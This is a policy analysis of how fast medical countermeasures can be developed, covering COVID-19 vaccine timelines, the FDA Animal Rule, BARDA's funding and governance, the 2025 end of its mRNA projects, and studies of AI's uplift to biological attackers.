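Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine reached authorisation 11 months after Chinese authorities shared the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Scientists at Moderna and NIH settled the vaccine's sequence two days after the genome was shared, and the first trial volunteer received a dose on 16 March, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Moderna had shipped the first batch for that trial on 24 February, Clinical Trials Arena reported, so making the vaccine took up most of the time between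 settling the sequence and giving the first dose.

The phase 3 trial began on 27 July and produced its first efficacy result on 16 November, according to *A Scoping Insight on Potential Prophylactics, Vaccines and Therapeutic Weaponry*. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December, four days after the first Americans received Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine. WHYY's *Half of all U.S. adults are now fully vaccinated against COVID-19* (2021) reported that half of US adults were fully vaccinated with one of the available vaccines by 25 May 2021.

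| Stage | Days | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Genome to final design | 2 | 0.4 per cent |
| Design to first human dose | 63 | 13 per cent |
| First dose to start of phase 3 | 133 | 27 per cent |
| Start of phase 3 to first efficacy result | 112 | 22 per cent |
| Result to authorisation | 32 | 6 per cent |
| Authorisation to half of US adults fully vaccinated | 158 | 32 per cent |
| Total | 500 | |

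If the design had been instant, the country would have reached the same point on day 498. But the two days don't include the years NIH scientists had already spent working out how to make the coronavirus's spike protein in a form suitable for a vaccine. AI could save much more time on a family of viruses that nobody has studied so closely.

### What a faster start is worth

Computer engineers use a formula for this problem, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) traces to work by Amdahl in 1967. If a share p of the time is spent on work that becomes s times faster, and everything else stays the same, then:

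overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a ten-year project spends two years on discovery. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, it takes 0.2 years and the whole project takes 8.2, an overall speed-up of 1.22. Making discovery twenty times faster would save only about five more weeks. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper about designing computer chips, gives an overall speed-up of 1.235 for the twentyfold case. The limit is 1.25, because even instant discovery leaves eight years of other work.

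The later stages of development typically cost $11.50 for every dollar spent on discovery and early work through phase 1, according to Johnson and colleagues. If AI made everything through phase 1 free, the total cost would fall by only 8 per cent.

This arithmetic leaves out the chance that a candidate fails. Operation Warp Speed backed six COVID-19 vaccines. If each of six candidates has a 30 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one works is 88 per cent. At 44 per cent each, the figure from the earlier example of better phase 1 results, it rises to 97 per cent. AI that finds better candidates could therefore be more useful than AI that finds the same ones sooner.

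AI may speed up more than discovery. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) models a three-year research project with 24 months of mental work, nine months of laboratory work and three months of waiting for biological processes such as cell growth. If future AI made the mental work 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months, including the same three months of waiting.

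In August 2025, they estimated that the AI of the time could roughly double the speed of both kinds of work, which would bring the project down to 19.5 months. That speedup estimate may already be too low. But seven of the eight senior researchers they surveyed thought a 25-fold gain in running experiments was unrealistic. One pointed out that drawing blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time regardless of the software.

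### Where the time went in 2020

Vaccine companies saved most of their time in 2020 by doing several steps at once. They normally finish one trial phase before paying for the next, partly because the later phases cost the most. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before completing phase 1. Companies also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The government took on much of the financial risk and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020.

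One company told GAO that it reviewed its data and prepared for phase 3 in three weeks, although the review alone might normally take six months. Another had more than ten animal safety studies of vaccines using the same technology, so it did not need new ones. Moderna had tested mRNA vaccines on more than 2,000 volunteers in nine trials since 2015, according to its chief executive (Bancel, 2020, *Moderna’s mRNA Vaccine Against COVID-19 Receives FDA Emergency Use Authorization*).

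Some of the remaining time was much harder to cut. Volunteers in Moderna's phase 3 trial received two doses 28 days apart, and the FDA based its decision on a median of two months' follow-up. The dosing interval and follow-up together took about three months.

Researchers also had to wait for people to catch the disease. Suppose 15,000 volunteers receive a placebo and the trial needs 150 of them to fall ill. That takes one month if 1 per cent fall ill each month, but ten months if only 0.1 per cent do. COVID-19 was spreading so widely that the trials quickly recorded enough cases, but a trial of this kind may never show whether a vaccine against a rare disease works.

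### The Animal Rule

Almost nobody catches inhalational anthrax, and exposing volunteers to it would be unethical. Since 2002 the FDA has had a way to approve countermeasures in this position, known as the Animal Rule. The agency can accept animal studies as evidence that a product works, provided the condition is life-threatening or otherwise serious and no other route to approval is available. FDA's *Animal Rule Information* sets out four conditions:

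- Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the product prevents it.
- The product works in more than one species expected to respond as humans would, or in a single species that is a well-established model.
- The studies measure a benefit that matters to people, usually survival.
- Data from animals and humans allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

The company must still test the product's safety in people. It must also plan to study how well the product works in patients if an emergency makes that possible.

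Raxibacumab, an anthrax treatment developed under Project BioShield, was the first antibody approved under the FDA's Animal Rule. Antibiotics kill anthrax bacteria but have no direct effect on the toxin the bacteria release. Of the 11 people who developed inhalational anthrax in the 2001 attacks, five died despite intensive care. *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax* (Tsai and Morris, 2015) explains that the drug blocks part of the toxin, which gives patients time to make their own antibodies.

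In the main studies, 44.4 per cent of the rabbits and 64.3 per cent of the monkeys that received the approved dose survived, while none of the untreated animals did. More than 300 healthy adults took the drug in safety trials. Their side effects were generally mild to moderate and no more frequent than with a placebo.

The FDA then asked whether the antibody would add anything for patients taking antibiotics. This was hard to test because nearly every animal that got antibiotics early survived. The developer, Human Genome Sciences, had to design a new experiment that treated rabbits late. With an antibiotic alone, 24 of 37 survived, compared with 32 of 39 on both drugs. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the FDA's advisers voted overwhelmingly that the combination would help patients.

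That work, along with studies of brain lesions in some of the animals that died, added two years and more than $10 million. Human Genome Sciences had started developing the drug soon after the 2001 attacks, and the FDA approved it in December 2012. Morris and Tsai, a BARDA official, estimate that development took about as long as it would have by the ordinary route. AI might have found the antibody sooner, but answering the FDA's later questions required more animal experiments.

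The rule also suits familiar threats better than new ones. The biological threats on the FDA's list of approvals are anthrax, botulism, plague and smallpox, which scientists have studied for decades. In the first weeks of an attack with an unfamiliar or altered pathogen, scientists might not know how it causes disease or which animals respond to it as people do. Without that knowledge, a company could not meet the first two conditions, even with an effective drug.

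### Emergency use authorisation

The FDA can temporarily allow people to use an unapproved product after the HHS Secretary declares that an emergency justifies it. The company must provide evidence that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, among other requirements. The FDA expects a vaccine maker to apply for a full licence later.

"May be effective" is a lower standard than approval requires, but the FDA asked for more than that from COVID-19 vaccines: phase 3 data that showed safety and effectiveness in "a clear and compelling manner". This was sensible because the vaccines were for hundreds of millions of healthy people, and a serious side effect could harm many of them and put others off vaccination. The FDA accepted two months of follow-up, which saved about four months because a licence application typically includes at least six.

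The FDA's review left little time for AI to save. Moderna's vaccine was authorised 32 days after its first efficacy result. In that time the company had to apply, and the agency's reviewers covered manufacturing, the factories, data integrity and labelling as well as the trial (FDA, 2020).

Treatments can move somewhat faster because researchers can test them on people who are already ill. Regeneron began a phase 3 trial of its COVID-19 antibodies in early June 2020, had results by September and received authorisation in November.

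### Whether AI can shorten the later steps

The clearest progress in 2025 and 2026 has been in safety testing. In April 2025 the FDA announced plans to replace some animal tests with computer models and lab-grown human tissue. Software might, for example, predict an antibody's side effects from how it spreads through the body. A year later, the FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) reported that the agency had ended unnecessary six-month primate studies for monoclonal antibodies. It also listed a first AI-based drug development tool among the year's achievements.

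*FDA Reaches Key Goals for Reduction of Animal Testing in Drug Development* (Haigney, 2026) describes the guidance on primate testing as a draft. In December 2025 the Senate passed a bill to replace "animal" with the broader term "nonclinical" in parts of the FDA's rules (Buntz, 2025), and the House passed its own version in July 2026. By September, the FDA had updated its rules on non-animal testing, according to Veterinary Practice News.

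These changes could make ordinary drug development cheaper, but they may save little time in an emergency. Six-month animal studies matter mostly for drugs that patients take for long periods, and an antibody used in an outbreak may need only one dose. In 2020, vaccine companies ran some animal studies alongside human trials, so dropping those studies would not have made the vaccines available much sooner. When the FDA published draft guidance on validating the new methods, it noted that companies must still submit safety data before they test a drug in people. Approval under the Animal Rule also depends on showing that a product works in living animals.

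Better trial design could save more time. For influenza vaccines, researchers can measure an immune response known to predict protection, so they do not have to wait for volunteers to fall ill. Partly for this reason, distribution of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic vaccine began less than six months after scientists identified the virus's sequence. AI may help find similar markers, but this requires blood samples from earlier trials.

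Moderna's dates give a rough idea of how much time a marker could save. The company took 342 days to get from genome to authorisation. Suppose 130 of those days could not be shortened: 40 for the first volunteers to receive two doses and respond, and 90 for the doses and follow-up in phase 3. AI might speed up the other 212. If the FDA trusted a marker enough to accept a small trial, the 90 days in phase 3 would no longer be needed.

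| Speed of the other work | With a full phase 3 trial | With a trusted marker |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 342 days | 252 days |
| Twice as fast | 236 days | 146 days |
| Ten times as fast | 151 days | 61 days |

The White House's American Pandemic Preparedness Plan set a goal of developing a vaccine within 100 days. In this example, only a tenfold speed-up combined with a trusted marker would meet that goal. A small trial also reveals less about safety. Even Moderna's trial of 30,000 people was far too small to measure the rate of severe allergic reactions, which was 2.5 per million doses in early monitoring.

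AI has achieved less in manufacturing. The FDA's progress report covers testing but not production control. Software could plausibly raise a factory's output by adjusting conditions as a batch grows, or catch a bad batch early. But many of the problems in 2020 were shortages. One plant waited four to 12 weeks for supplies that normally shipped within a week. Too few facilities could fill vials, and officials asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people for quality control.

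Operation Warp Speed aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of that month companies had released 63.7 million, enough to give two doses to about 32 million people.

A few months later, the main limit was people's willingness to take the vaccine. *COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage Among Adults* (Diesel, Sterrett and colleagues, 2021) reports that all US adults were eligible by 19 April 2021, but the share starting vaccination each week then fell in every age group. By 22 May, 80 per cent of people aged 65 or over had received at least one dose, compared with 38 per cent of those aged 18 to 29. About a quarter of adults under 40 surveyed said they probably or definitely would not get the vaccine. Designing the vaccine faster would not have changed their minds, and might have made some of them trust it less.

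### What BARDA could do in advance

BARDA can pay for much of the slow work before anyone knows what the next pathogen will be. Before 2020, no vaccine against the group of coronaviruses that includes the COVID-19 virus had gone beyond early trials. If one had, and its results had settled the dose and basic safety questions for Moderna's technology, Moderna might have been able to start phase 3 six weeks after the first human dose. That would have saved three months, compared with two days from designing the vaccine instantly.

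This is a good reason to take adaptable vaccines through phase 2 even if the disease they target never spreads. The trials could also identify markers of protection for related viruses. When HHS cancelled mRNA projects in 2025, it removed some of this preparation along with the vaccines.

Factories need similar preparation. Johnson and colleagues argue that a plant needs trained staff, working quality systems and processes that the FDA regularly inspects, as well as spare buildings and equipment. They conclude that it has to make products between emergencies. BARDA could support this by regularly ordering vaccines against existing diseases.

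The 2022 mpox outbreak showed why production also needs rehearsal. The government had already bought JYNNEOS, but it had not arranged in advance for a company to put the stored vaccine into vials, and the FDA had not inspected a plant critical to the supply. Doses from that plant were unusable in the United States until late July, according to *Maintaining Warp Speed* (O'Leary, Barnes-Weise and colleagues, 2023).

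The vaccine project in BARDA's open call, which has a six-month deadline, is already a partial rehearsal for a response. A fuller exercise would continue past the application for human trials until the company had filled and released a large batch of vials. It would cost more, but it could reveal a missing contract or an overdue inspection before either delayed a real response.

Faster discovery still matters where no good candidate exists, as with small-molecule drugs for filoviruses or a vaccine against HIV, which developers have sought for decades. In those cases, more trials and factories would help little until someone finds a product that works.

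### Just-in-time capability and stockpiles

O'Leary and colleagues want the government to rely less on "just-in-case" stockpiles for particular threats and more on the ability to make countermeasures "just in time". They want it to fund technologies that developers can reprogram for a new pathogen, that factories can scale up quickly, and that have everyday uses to keep those factories busy. Under their proposal, one official would manage the whole process and have the money to act quickly, as the leaders of Operation Warp Speed did.

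There are far too many possible pathogens to stockpile a product for each, and every product added brings a permanent replacement cost. A factory that makes vaccines already in use can cover part of its costs by selling them.

Johnson and colleagues warn that existing vaccine and antibody technologies, though flexible, may not work for every disease, and that the success against COVID-19 may not be repeatable. They also point out that a licensed product in storage can cut the response from months to hours. As BARDA officials, Johnson and Disbrow have an interest in funding for both flexible technologies and stockpiled products, but the difference in speed is hard to dispute.

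Standing capacity is also hard to fund once an emergency ends. In 2022, after demand had fallen, BARDA was struggling to maintain the manufacturing base it had expanded for COVID-19. O'Leary and colleagues acknowledge that Operation Warp Speed was temporary and built around a single disease. Its purchase agreements also gave the government too little control over later versions of the vaccines. A permanent programme would need steadier funding and better contracts.

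The choice depends partly on the threat. After an anthrax attack, people who had inhaled the spores would need treatment quickly, but the existing vaccine takes more than two months to produce enough protective antibodies. A new vaccine that arrived in 100 days would be too late for them, so the government needs to stockpile antibiotics and antitoxins. With a new contagious virus, there may be nothing suitable to stockpile, but many of the people at risk could still be uninfected when the first doses of a new vaccine arrived.

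## Who decides what BARDA can spend and on what

Congress sets BARDA's powers and funds it one year at a time, but BARDA needs funding that lasts for years to prepare trials and factories before an outbreak. The agency also does not fully control which projects it funds. PHEMCE recommends which threats should come first, and the HHS secretary can approve, redirect or end the work.

### A preparedness law that has lapsed

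Congress normally governs a programme through an authorising law, which creates the programme and sets out what it may do, and an appropriations law, which provides the money. An authorising law, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, created BARDA in 2006. According to ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), the act also established the post of Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, who leads ASPR.

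Congress renewed the act in 2013 and 2019 but let its core authorities expire in 2023. BARDA still signs contracts because Congress still funds it. Murphy (2026) explains in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* that Congress has kept many of the act's programmes going through stopgap spending laws. Appropriators are used to such lapses. The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* accompanying the 2027 spending bill, tells agencies to list the last year Congress authorised each programme.

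The lapse has mainly damaged companies' confidence. A company considering a ten-year project cannot tell which powers and programmes Congress will keep, so it has another reason to doubt that the government will pay. BARDA also works under an act that Congress last renewed in full before COVID-19.

Congress came close to renewing the act in December 2024, when negotiators included its renewal in an end-of-year spending package. They removed it, along with much else, after members of President-elect Trump's transition team objected to the package's size and scope. On 24 November 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a new version. Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) presents it as a way to put federal preparedness programmes "back on solid footing".

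The bill has support from both parties but very little time to pass. It will expire if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Unless leaders attach it to a larger package, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### The yearly appropriation

BARDA's annual funding falls under three main headings: advanced development, BioShield and pandemic influenza. For fiscal 2026, Congress provided about $1 billion for advanced development and $850 million for BioShield, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the final bill, *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*.

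The summary does not list pandemic influenza separately, but the 2025 figures allow a rough estimate. BARDA received $2.148 billion that year, of which $825 million was for BioShield. If advanced development received about $1 billion, as it did in 2026, roughly $300 million was left for influenza. The same influenza funding in 2026 would bring BARDA's total to about $2.15 billion.

The $1.8 billion that CIDRAP and others give for 2026 is the President's proposal, which would have cut BARDA's funding by 17 per cent. Congress appears to have kept the funding almost level, and it gave the stockpile about $1 billion instead of the proposed $750 million, so a President's request is a poor guide to what BARDA will receive.

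Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a full-year budget. The bill that the House Appropriations Committee sent to the full House on 11 June would provide $189.3 billion for health, labour and education programmes, 3 per cent less than in 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, 2026). House Appropriations Committee Democrats calculated that HHS would lose $4.5 billion, but the Republicans who wrote the bill named biodefence as one of their priorities.

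The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its bill until 16 November. It recommended about $210 billion for the same departments, some $20 billion more than the House committee. BARDA is a very small part of either total, so its funding could still rise under the smaller House bill or fall under the Senate's. BARDA cannot know its budget for the year until the two chambers settle the $20 billion difference.

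Until then, BARDA depends on stopgap funding, which usually keeps agencies at about the previous year's rate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a draft dated 8 December, would extend the stopgap from 11 December to 19 March 2027, almost halfway through the fiscal year. An agency can keep existing contracts going on these terms but can't easily commit to a large new one.

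Appropriators also influence how BARDA divides its money. In the report on an earlier bill, senators told BARDA to spend at least $10 million on countermeasures against Disease X, according to *Senate appropriators advance spending bill rejecting White House cuts to medical research*, an article from GHTC, a coalition that promotes global health research. That minimum would be about 1 per cent of BARDA's money for advanced development. Directions in a committee report are not legally binding, but agencies usually follow them because they need the same committee's support the next year.

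In their statement on the 2027 bill, senators also ask departments to consult them at least four weeks before announcing any action on a programme the committee has given directions about. This would give Congress time to object, but not the power to stop the secretary.

### What the agencies say they need

Congress requires ASPR to publish a five-year estimate of countermeasure costs and to update it by 15 March each year. The latest edition came out on 15 July 2026, more than two years after the previous one and five weeks after the House committee finished its 2027 bill.

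BARDA needs an estimated $37.1 billion for fiscal 2025 to 2029. If funding stayed at the level the President proposed for 2026, it would receive $9.3 billion.

| Fiscal year | Estimated need | Funding if it stays at the level proposed for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $2.148 billion | $2.148 billion |
| 2026 | $1.783 billion | $1.783 billion |
| 2027 | $13.735 billion | $1.783 billion |
| 2028 | $8.514 billion | $1.783 billion |
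| 2029 | $10.964 billion | $1.783 billion |
| Total | $37.144 billion | $9.282 billion |

The whole shortfall is in the last three years. The agencies used the amount Congress had provided for 2025 and the President's proposal for 2026, so neither figure is an estimate of need. For 2027 they estimated needing more than seven times the 2026 level. BARDA accounts for $27.9 billion of the $33.5 billion shortfall across HHS.

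These figures are the agencies' own professional judgement. ASPR states that they do not account for "competing priorities or budget totals", which the President has to consider when preparing a budget. Because the agencies do not have to give anything up, they have little reason to leave a useful project off the list. Prashant Yadav, a specialist in countermeasure supply at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the document lacks a cohesive plan of action.

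The estimate also leaves out emergency funding, which paid for much of the work on COVID-19. Congress would probably spend heavily once another pandemic had begun, so the gap in annual funding overstates the gap in eventual spending. But emergency money arrives too late to pay for trials that companies should complete before a pandemic.

The estimate is therefore weak evidence that BARDA should receive $37 billion, but better evidence of how much BARDA has to leave out. At the funding level proposed for 2026, BARDA could pay for about one-sixth of what the agencies want it to do from 2027 to 2029, so it matters a great deal who chooses that sixth.

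### PHEMCE's advice and the secretary's authority

PHEMCE is supposed to guide BARDA's choice of what to fund. Its analyses put emerging respiratory diseases and drug-resistant infections first, and pandemic influenza receives more money in the five-year estimate than any other single threat. The 2019 law gave PHEMCE a formal process to review and propose investments, according to ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026), but PHEMCE cannot fund them itself.

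The people who would use the products have little say. Andy Pickett, who runs emergency preparedness at Pennsylvania's health department, argued at a Johns Hopkins panel that PHEMCE gives them no voice or vote. Murphy notes that this matters more now that an executive order has proposed making states responsible for their own readiness, including their medical supplies. PHEMCE might recommend a drug that performs very well in a trial but that a county health department cannot store or give out.

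Outside scientists advise the secretary and ASPR through the National Biodefense Science Board, which considers, among other subjects, how advances in biotechnology may affect preparedness. The secretary appoints all 13 members. ASPR was looking for new members in October (ASPR, 2026).

The secretary's authority over BARDA's projects is much more direct. Federal contracts normally allow the government to end work for its own convenience and pay only for costs the company has already incurred. The secretary does not need to show that a product failed a milestone or get PHEMCE's agreement. In 2025 Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. used this authority to wind down BARDA's mRNA vaccine development.

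### The end of BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects

An mRNA vaccine gives human cells temporary instructions to make part of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognise it. To target another virus, a manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps most of the production process. This is why Moderna could move quickly in 2020.

The cuts began in late May 2025, when HHS ended an award to Moderna and the University of Texas Medical Branch for a vaccine against H5N1 bird flu, according to CIDRAP's *HHS scraps further work on life-saving mRNA vaccine platform*. The virus was spreading widely in animals at the time. On 5 August, HHS announced that BARDA would wind down its mRNA vaccine development, which affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million.

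News reports often described these as 22 cancelled contracts, but HHS's own list is more varied.

| What HHS did | Organisations it named |
|---|---|
| Ended contracts | Emory University, Tiba Biotech |
| Removed mRNA work from wider contracts | Luminary Labs, ModeX, Seqirus |
| Rejected or cancelled proposals before award | Pfizer, Sanofi Pasteur, CSL Seqirus, Gritstone and others |
| Restructured joint projects with the defence department | AAHI, AstraZeneca, HDT Bio, Moderna with the University of Texas Medical Branch |
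| Allowed late-stage contracts to finish | Arcturus, Amplitude |

Some of the $500 million was therefore money that companies had hoped to receive but BARDA had not yet promised. It is also unclear whether the total includes the bird flu award. CIDRAP counts that award among the 22, while HHS lists Moderna's work with the university only as a joint defence project that it restructured.

HHS said it would start no new mRNA projects, but it let Arcturus and Amplitude continue theirs so as to protect what taxpayers had already invested. It also told GHIC, which manages BARDA's venture investments, to stop buying shares in mRNA companies. Other uses of mRNA in the department could continue.

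Kennedy gave two main reasons. He said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections" such as COVID-19 and influenza. He also wanted vaccines that would keep working as viruses mutated. HHS did not name the studies behind these claims in its announcement.

There is some truth in both complaints. COVID-19 vaccines became less effective at preventing infection as new variants spread, and a vaccine that stopped people from catching and passing on the virus would be much better. But Jake Scott, an infectious disease doctor at Stanford, replied that no vaccine against influenza, COVID-19 or RSV, a common respiratory virus, has blocked all infections. Their main purpose is to prevent severe illness, which the mRNA vaccines did. Mutation is also a weaker argument against mRNA vaccines than against most others, because manufacturers can update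 them quickly.

HHS said the money would go to safer and broader technologies, including whole-virus vaccines and "novel platforms". A whole-virus vaccine contains the entire virus, usually killed. It could plausibly give broader protection because the immune system learns to recognise several parts of the virus, some of which may change less than others.

Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist at Baylor College of Medicine, thought whole-virus vaccines were the worst technology Kennedy could have picked. Manufacturers have to grow large amounts of the virus in eggs or cells, and they cannot know in advance whether a new virus will grow well. Hotez also pointed to a killed RSV vaccine from the 1960s. Eighty per cent of the vaccinated children went to hospital with severe respiratory disease, and two died. That case makes it hard to accept without new evidence that the older approach has the better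 safety record, though it does not prove that every whole-virus vaccine is dangerous.

The difference in speed is a stronger objection. Michael Osterholm, who directs CIDRAP, estimated that manufacturers using eggs would need 14 months to make enough influenza vaccine for about two billion people. He thought mRNA manufacturers could make enough for all eight billion within a year. That would be enough for about 140 million people a month with eggs and 670 million with mRNA, nearly five times as many. The mRNA figure assumes factories could get enough supplies and vials, which they struggled to do in 2020, but even half that rate would be a large improvement.

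Chris Meekins, a former deputy head of preparedness at HHS, argued that the decision "creates a national security vulnerability". In his view, the ability to make a vaccine quickly deters other countries from using certain biological weapons, because the weapons would do less damage. A state that expected its attack to work within days might not be deterred, so the argument is more convincing for a contagious agent that would take months to spread.

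BARDA is still pursuing some work on fast vaccines. ASPR's 2026 estimate includes next-generation vaccine technologies and improved seasonal influenza vaccines that might give some protection against new strains. For the Bundibugyo outbreak, BARDA turned to the adaptable technology behind ERVEBO. These projects may succeed, but the government stopped work on a technology that had already produced a vaccine in a pandemic, and it did so without first showing that a replacement could match it.

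### Relying on one department

BARDA uses many instruments so that the failure of one company or method does not ruin its plans. But Kennedy's decision affected development contracts, the RRPV consortium, the VITAL accelerator hub and the venture fund at once. A company that had spread its applications across all four would not have been protected, because all four depended on the same official.

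Suppose BARDA funds ten vaccine projects that use one technology, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that a secretary cancels them all, the figure falls to 78 per cent. Doubling the number of projects to 20 raises it only to 80 per cent.

Now suppose that two funders split the same ten projects equally, and that each has an independent 20 per cent chance of abandoning the technology. The chance of at least one success is then 89 per cent, so adding an independent decision-maker helps much more than adding ten projects.

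There are good arguments for keeping the decision in one place. Voters can hold a secretary accountable more easily than several committees, and a secretary who honestly believes a technology does not work should be able to stop paying for it. A single agency can also act quickly in an emergency and avoid funding the same work twice. If the mRNA projects had been missing their milestones, ending them would have been good management.

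HHS ended or changed the 22 projects because of a judgement about the technology they shared, without claiming that each had failed. Some were early projects that had no results yet. Large companies can continue some of this work with their own money, but they have much less reason to fund a pandemic influenza vaccine, which may never have a customer other than a government.

The decision also affects companies that don't work on mRNA. An AI company developing a new kind of vaccine now has to consider whether the next secretary will like it. BARDA cannot remove that doubt by writing a better contract, because the contract lets the government end it early.

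### NIH money and the defence department

A September 2026 agreement created a second federal channel for funding countermeasures. It lets the defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, award contracts using NIH money. The agreement's stated purpose is to support advanced development of countermeasures against pandemic influenza, emerging diseases, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

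NIH will supply scientific data, candidate products and a technical team, while the defence office will handle the contracts. This is arguably sensible, because the defence department has long experience of buying complicated products quickly, and its contracting methods were important in Operation Warp Speed. Soldiers and civilians would also need many of the same treatments after a biological attack.

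Senior Democrats on the House and Senate appropriations committees objected that DOD wanted to "siphon" into the defence budget billions of dollars that Congress had intended for NIH's biomedical research, according to Law360's *Lawmakers Say DOD To Divert NIH Funds For Defense Budget*. Their objection concerns Congress's control of spending as well as science, because appropriators set funding for health research and defence separately.

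The terms address part of this complaint. NIH has the final say over requirements for civilian products, and the defence office has the final say over products for troops. They must agree on the overall research agenda. NIH must also ensure that each order fits its own legal powers. Either side can leave with 180 days' notice.

The agreement is much less restrictive about amounts. NIH will set the sums order by order and can pay for the defence staff who manage the work, so Congress would have to follow the individual orders to learn how much had moved. The boundary with BARDA is also unclear. One of the laws that the U.S. Department of War and NIH cite covers the discovery and preclinical development of products against viruses with pandemic potential, but the agreement's purpose is to support advanced development. Congress created BARDA to do that job, but BARDA is not a party to the agreement.

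This arrangement could provide some of the independence that BARDA lacks, since defence officials might support a technology that an HHS secretary had rejected. It would probably not have saved the mRNA vaccines. An HHS agency provides the money, the HHS and defence secretaries serve the same President, and Kennedy's 2025 decision had already affected projects that BARDA ran with the defence department. The agreement's purpose clause also lists treatments, diagnostic tests and protective equipment but not vaccines, although another clause allows for "other medical countermeasures".

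### Who leads ASPR

The Senate must confirm the assistant secretary who leads ASPR and therefore oversees BARDA. The post had been vacant since President Trump's second term began in January 2025, according to Roll Call's *CDC, public health preparedness nominees advance in Senate* (2026). John Knox, the principal deputy, was running ASPR on an interim basis when it published the five-year estimate in July 2026.

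On 30 July a Senate committee voted 12 to 11, along party lines, to advance Sean Kaufman's nomination for the post. Bill Cassidy, the committee's Republican chairman, had sharply criticised Kaufman at his hearing for suggesting a link between vaccines and autism and for comments about the harms of mRNA vaccines. Cassidy supported him after private conversations, saying Kaufman had agreed to stay out of vaccine policymaking and would not be the "ultimate decision-maker" on mRNA vaccine research.

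By October, Kaufman held Knox's former position as principal deputy assistant secretary. His title suggests that the Senate had not yet confirmed him as assistant secretary.

Kaufman's assurance to Cassidy is an odd condition for someone who would oversee BARDA, because vaccines are a large part of its work and choosing which vaccine technologies to fund is hard to separate from vaccine policy. The assurance has no legal force. If Kaufman keeps it, Kennedy or officials who answer to him will make the decisions he gives up.

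## Whether countermeasures can offset AI-enabled attacks

Regardless of who controls it, BARDA's funding can make people safer from AI-enabled attacks only if defences improve faster than the attacks do. The argument for trying to make defences improve faster predates BARDA.

### The argument for favouring defence

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives an early example from China's Warring States era. Followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states. They also taught threatened cities how to defend themselves, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

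The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, arguing that society should speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it. *Differential technology development*, a 2022 paper by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, applied this to research funding and regulation. Some technologies make others less dangerous, and some are safer substitutes, as low-emission energy is for coal. Sandbrink and colleagues want governments to influence the order in which such technologies arrive.

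In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related case for what he called "defensive acceleration". He emphasised building defences more than slowing technology down, and he preferred defences that need no central authority. Cleaner indoor air fits that preference better than a federal stockpile.

The order in which a weapon and its countermeasure arrive matters because people are unprotected if the weapon comes first. Suppose attackers could make a weapon from 2030, a countermeasure will be available from 2034, and the chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year. The chance of an attack during the four unprotected years is then about 3.9 per cent. Bringing the countermeasure forward to 2032 cuts this to about 2 per cent. But AI can bring both dates forward. If it brings the weapon forward by two years and the countermeasure by only one, because trials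 and manufacturing still take time, the original four-year gap grows to five.

Paying for a countermeasure lowers the risk if four conditions hold:

- The countermeasure would not have come as soon without the money.
- It works against something attackers would use.
- It reaches people in time.
- The work does not help attackers more than it helps defenders.

A project can look good on each of these and still achieve little overall. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of bringing a product forward, and the product has a 30 per cent chance of working against the agent in an attack and a 50 per cent chance of arriving in time. All three would go well in only 7.5 per cent of attacks. If the product then halves the harm, the project reduces expected harm by 3.75 per cent. Help to attackers that raised the yearly chance of attack from 1 per cent to 1.04 per cent would cancel that benefit.

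### What is known about the threat

AI models can answer many practical questions about biology. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of specialists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. But answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying one out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading AI models from mid-2025 without the usual filters against biological misuse.

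Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. But the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be from 0.74 to 2.62.

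So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. The models are also about a year and a half old, and novices working alone are only one kind of attacker. On the other hand, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with AI found it less helpful by the end than in the second week.

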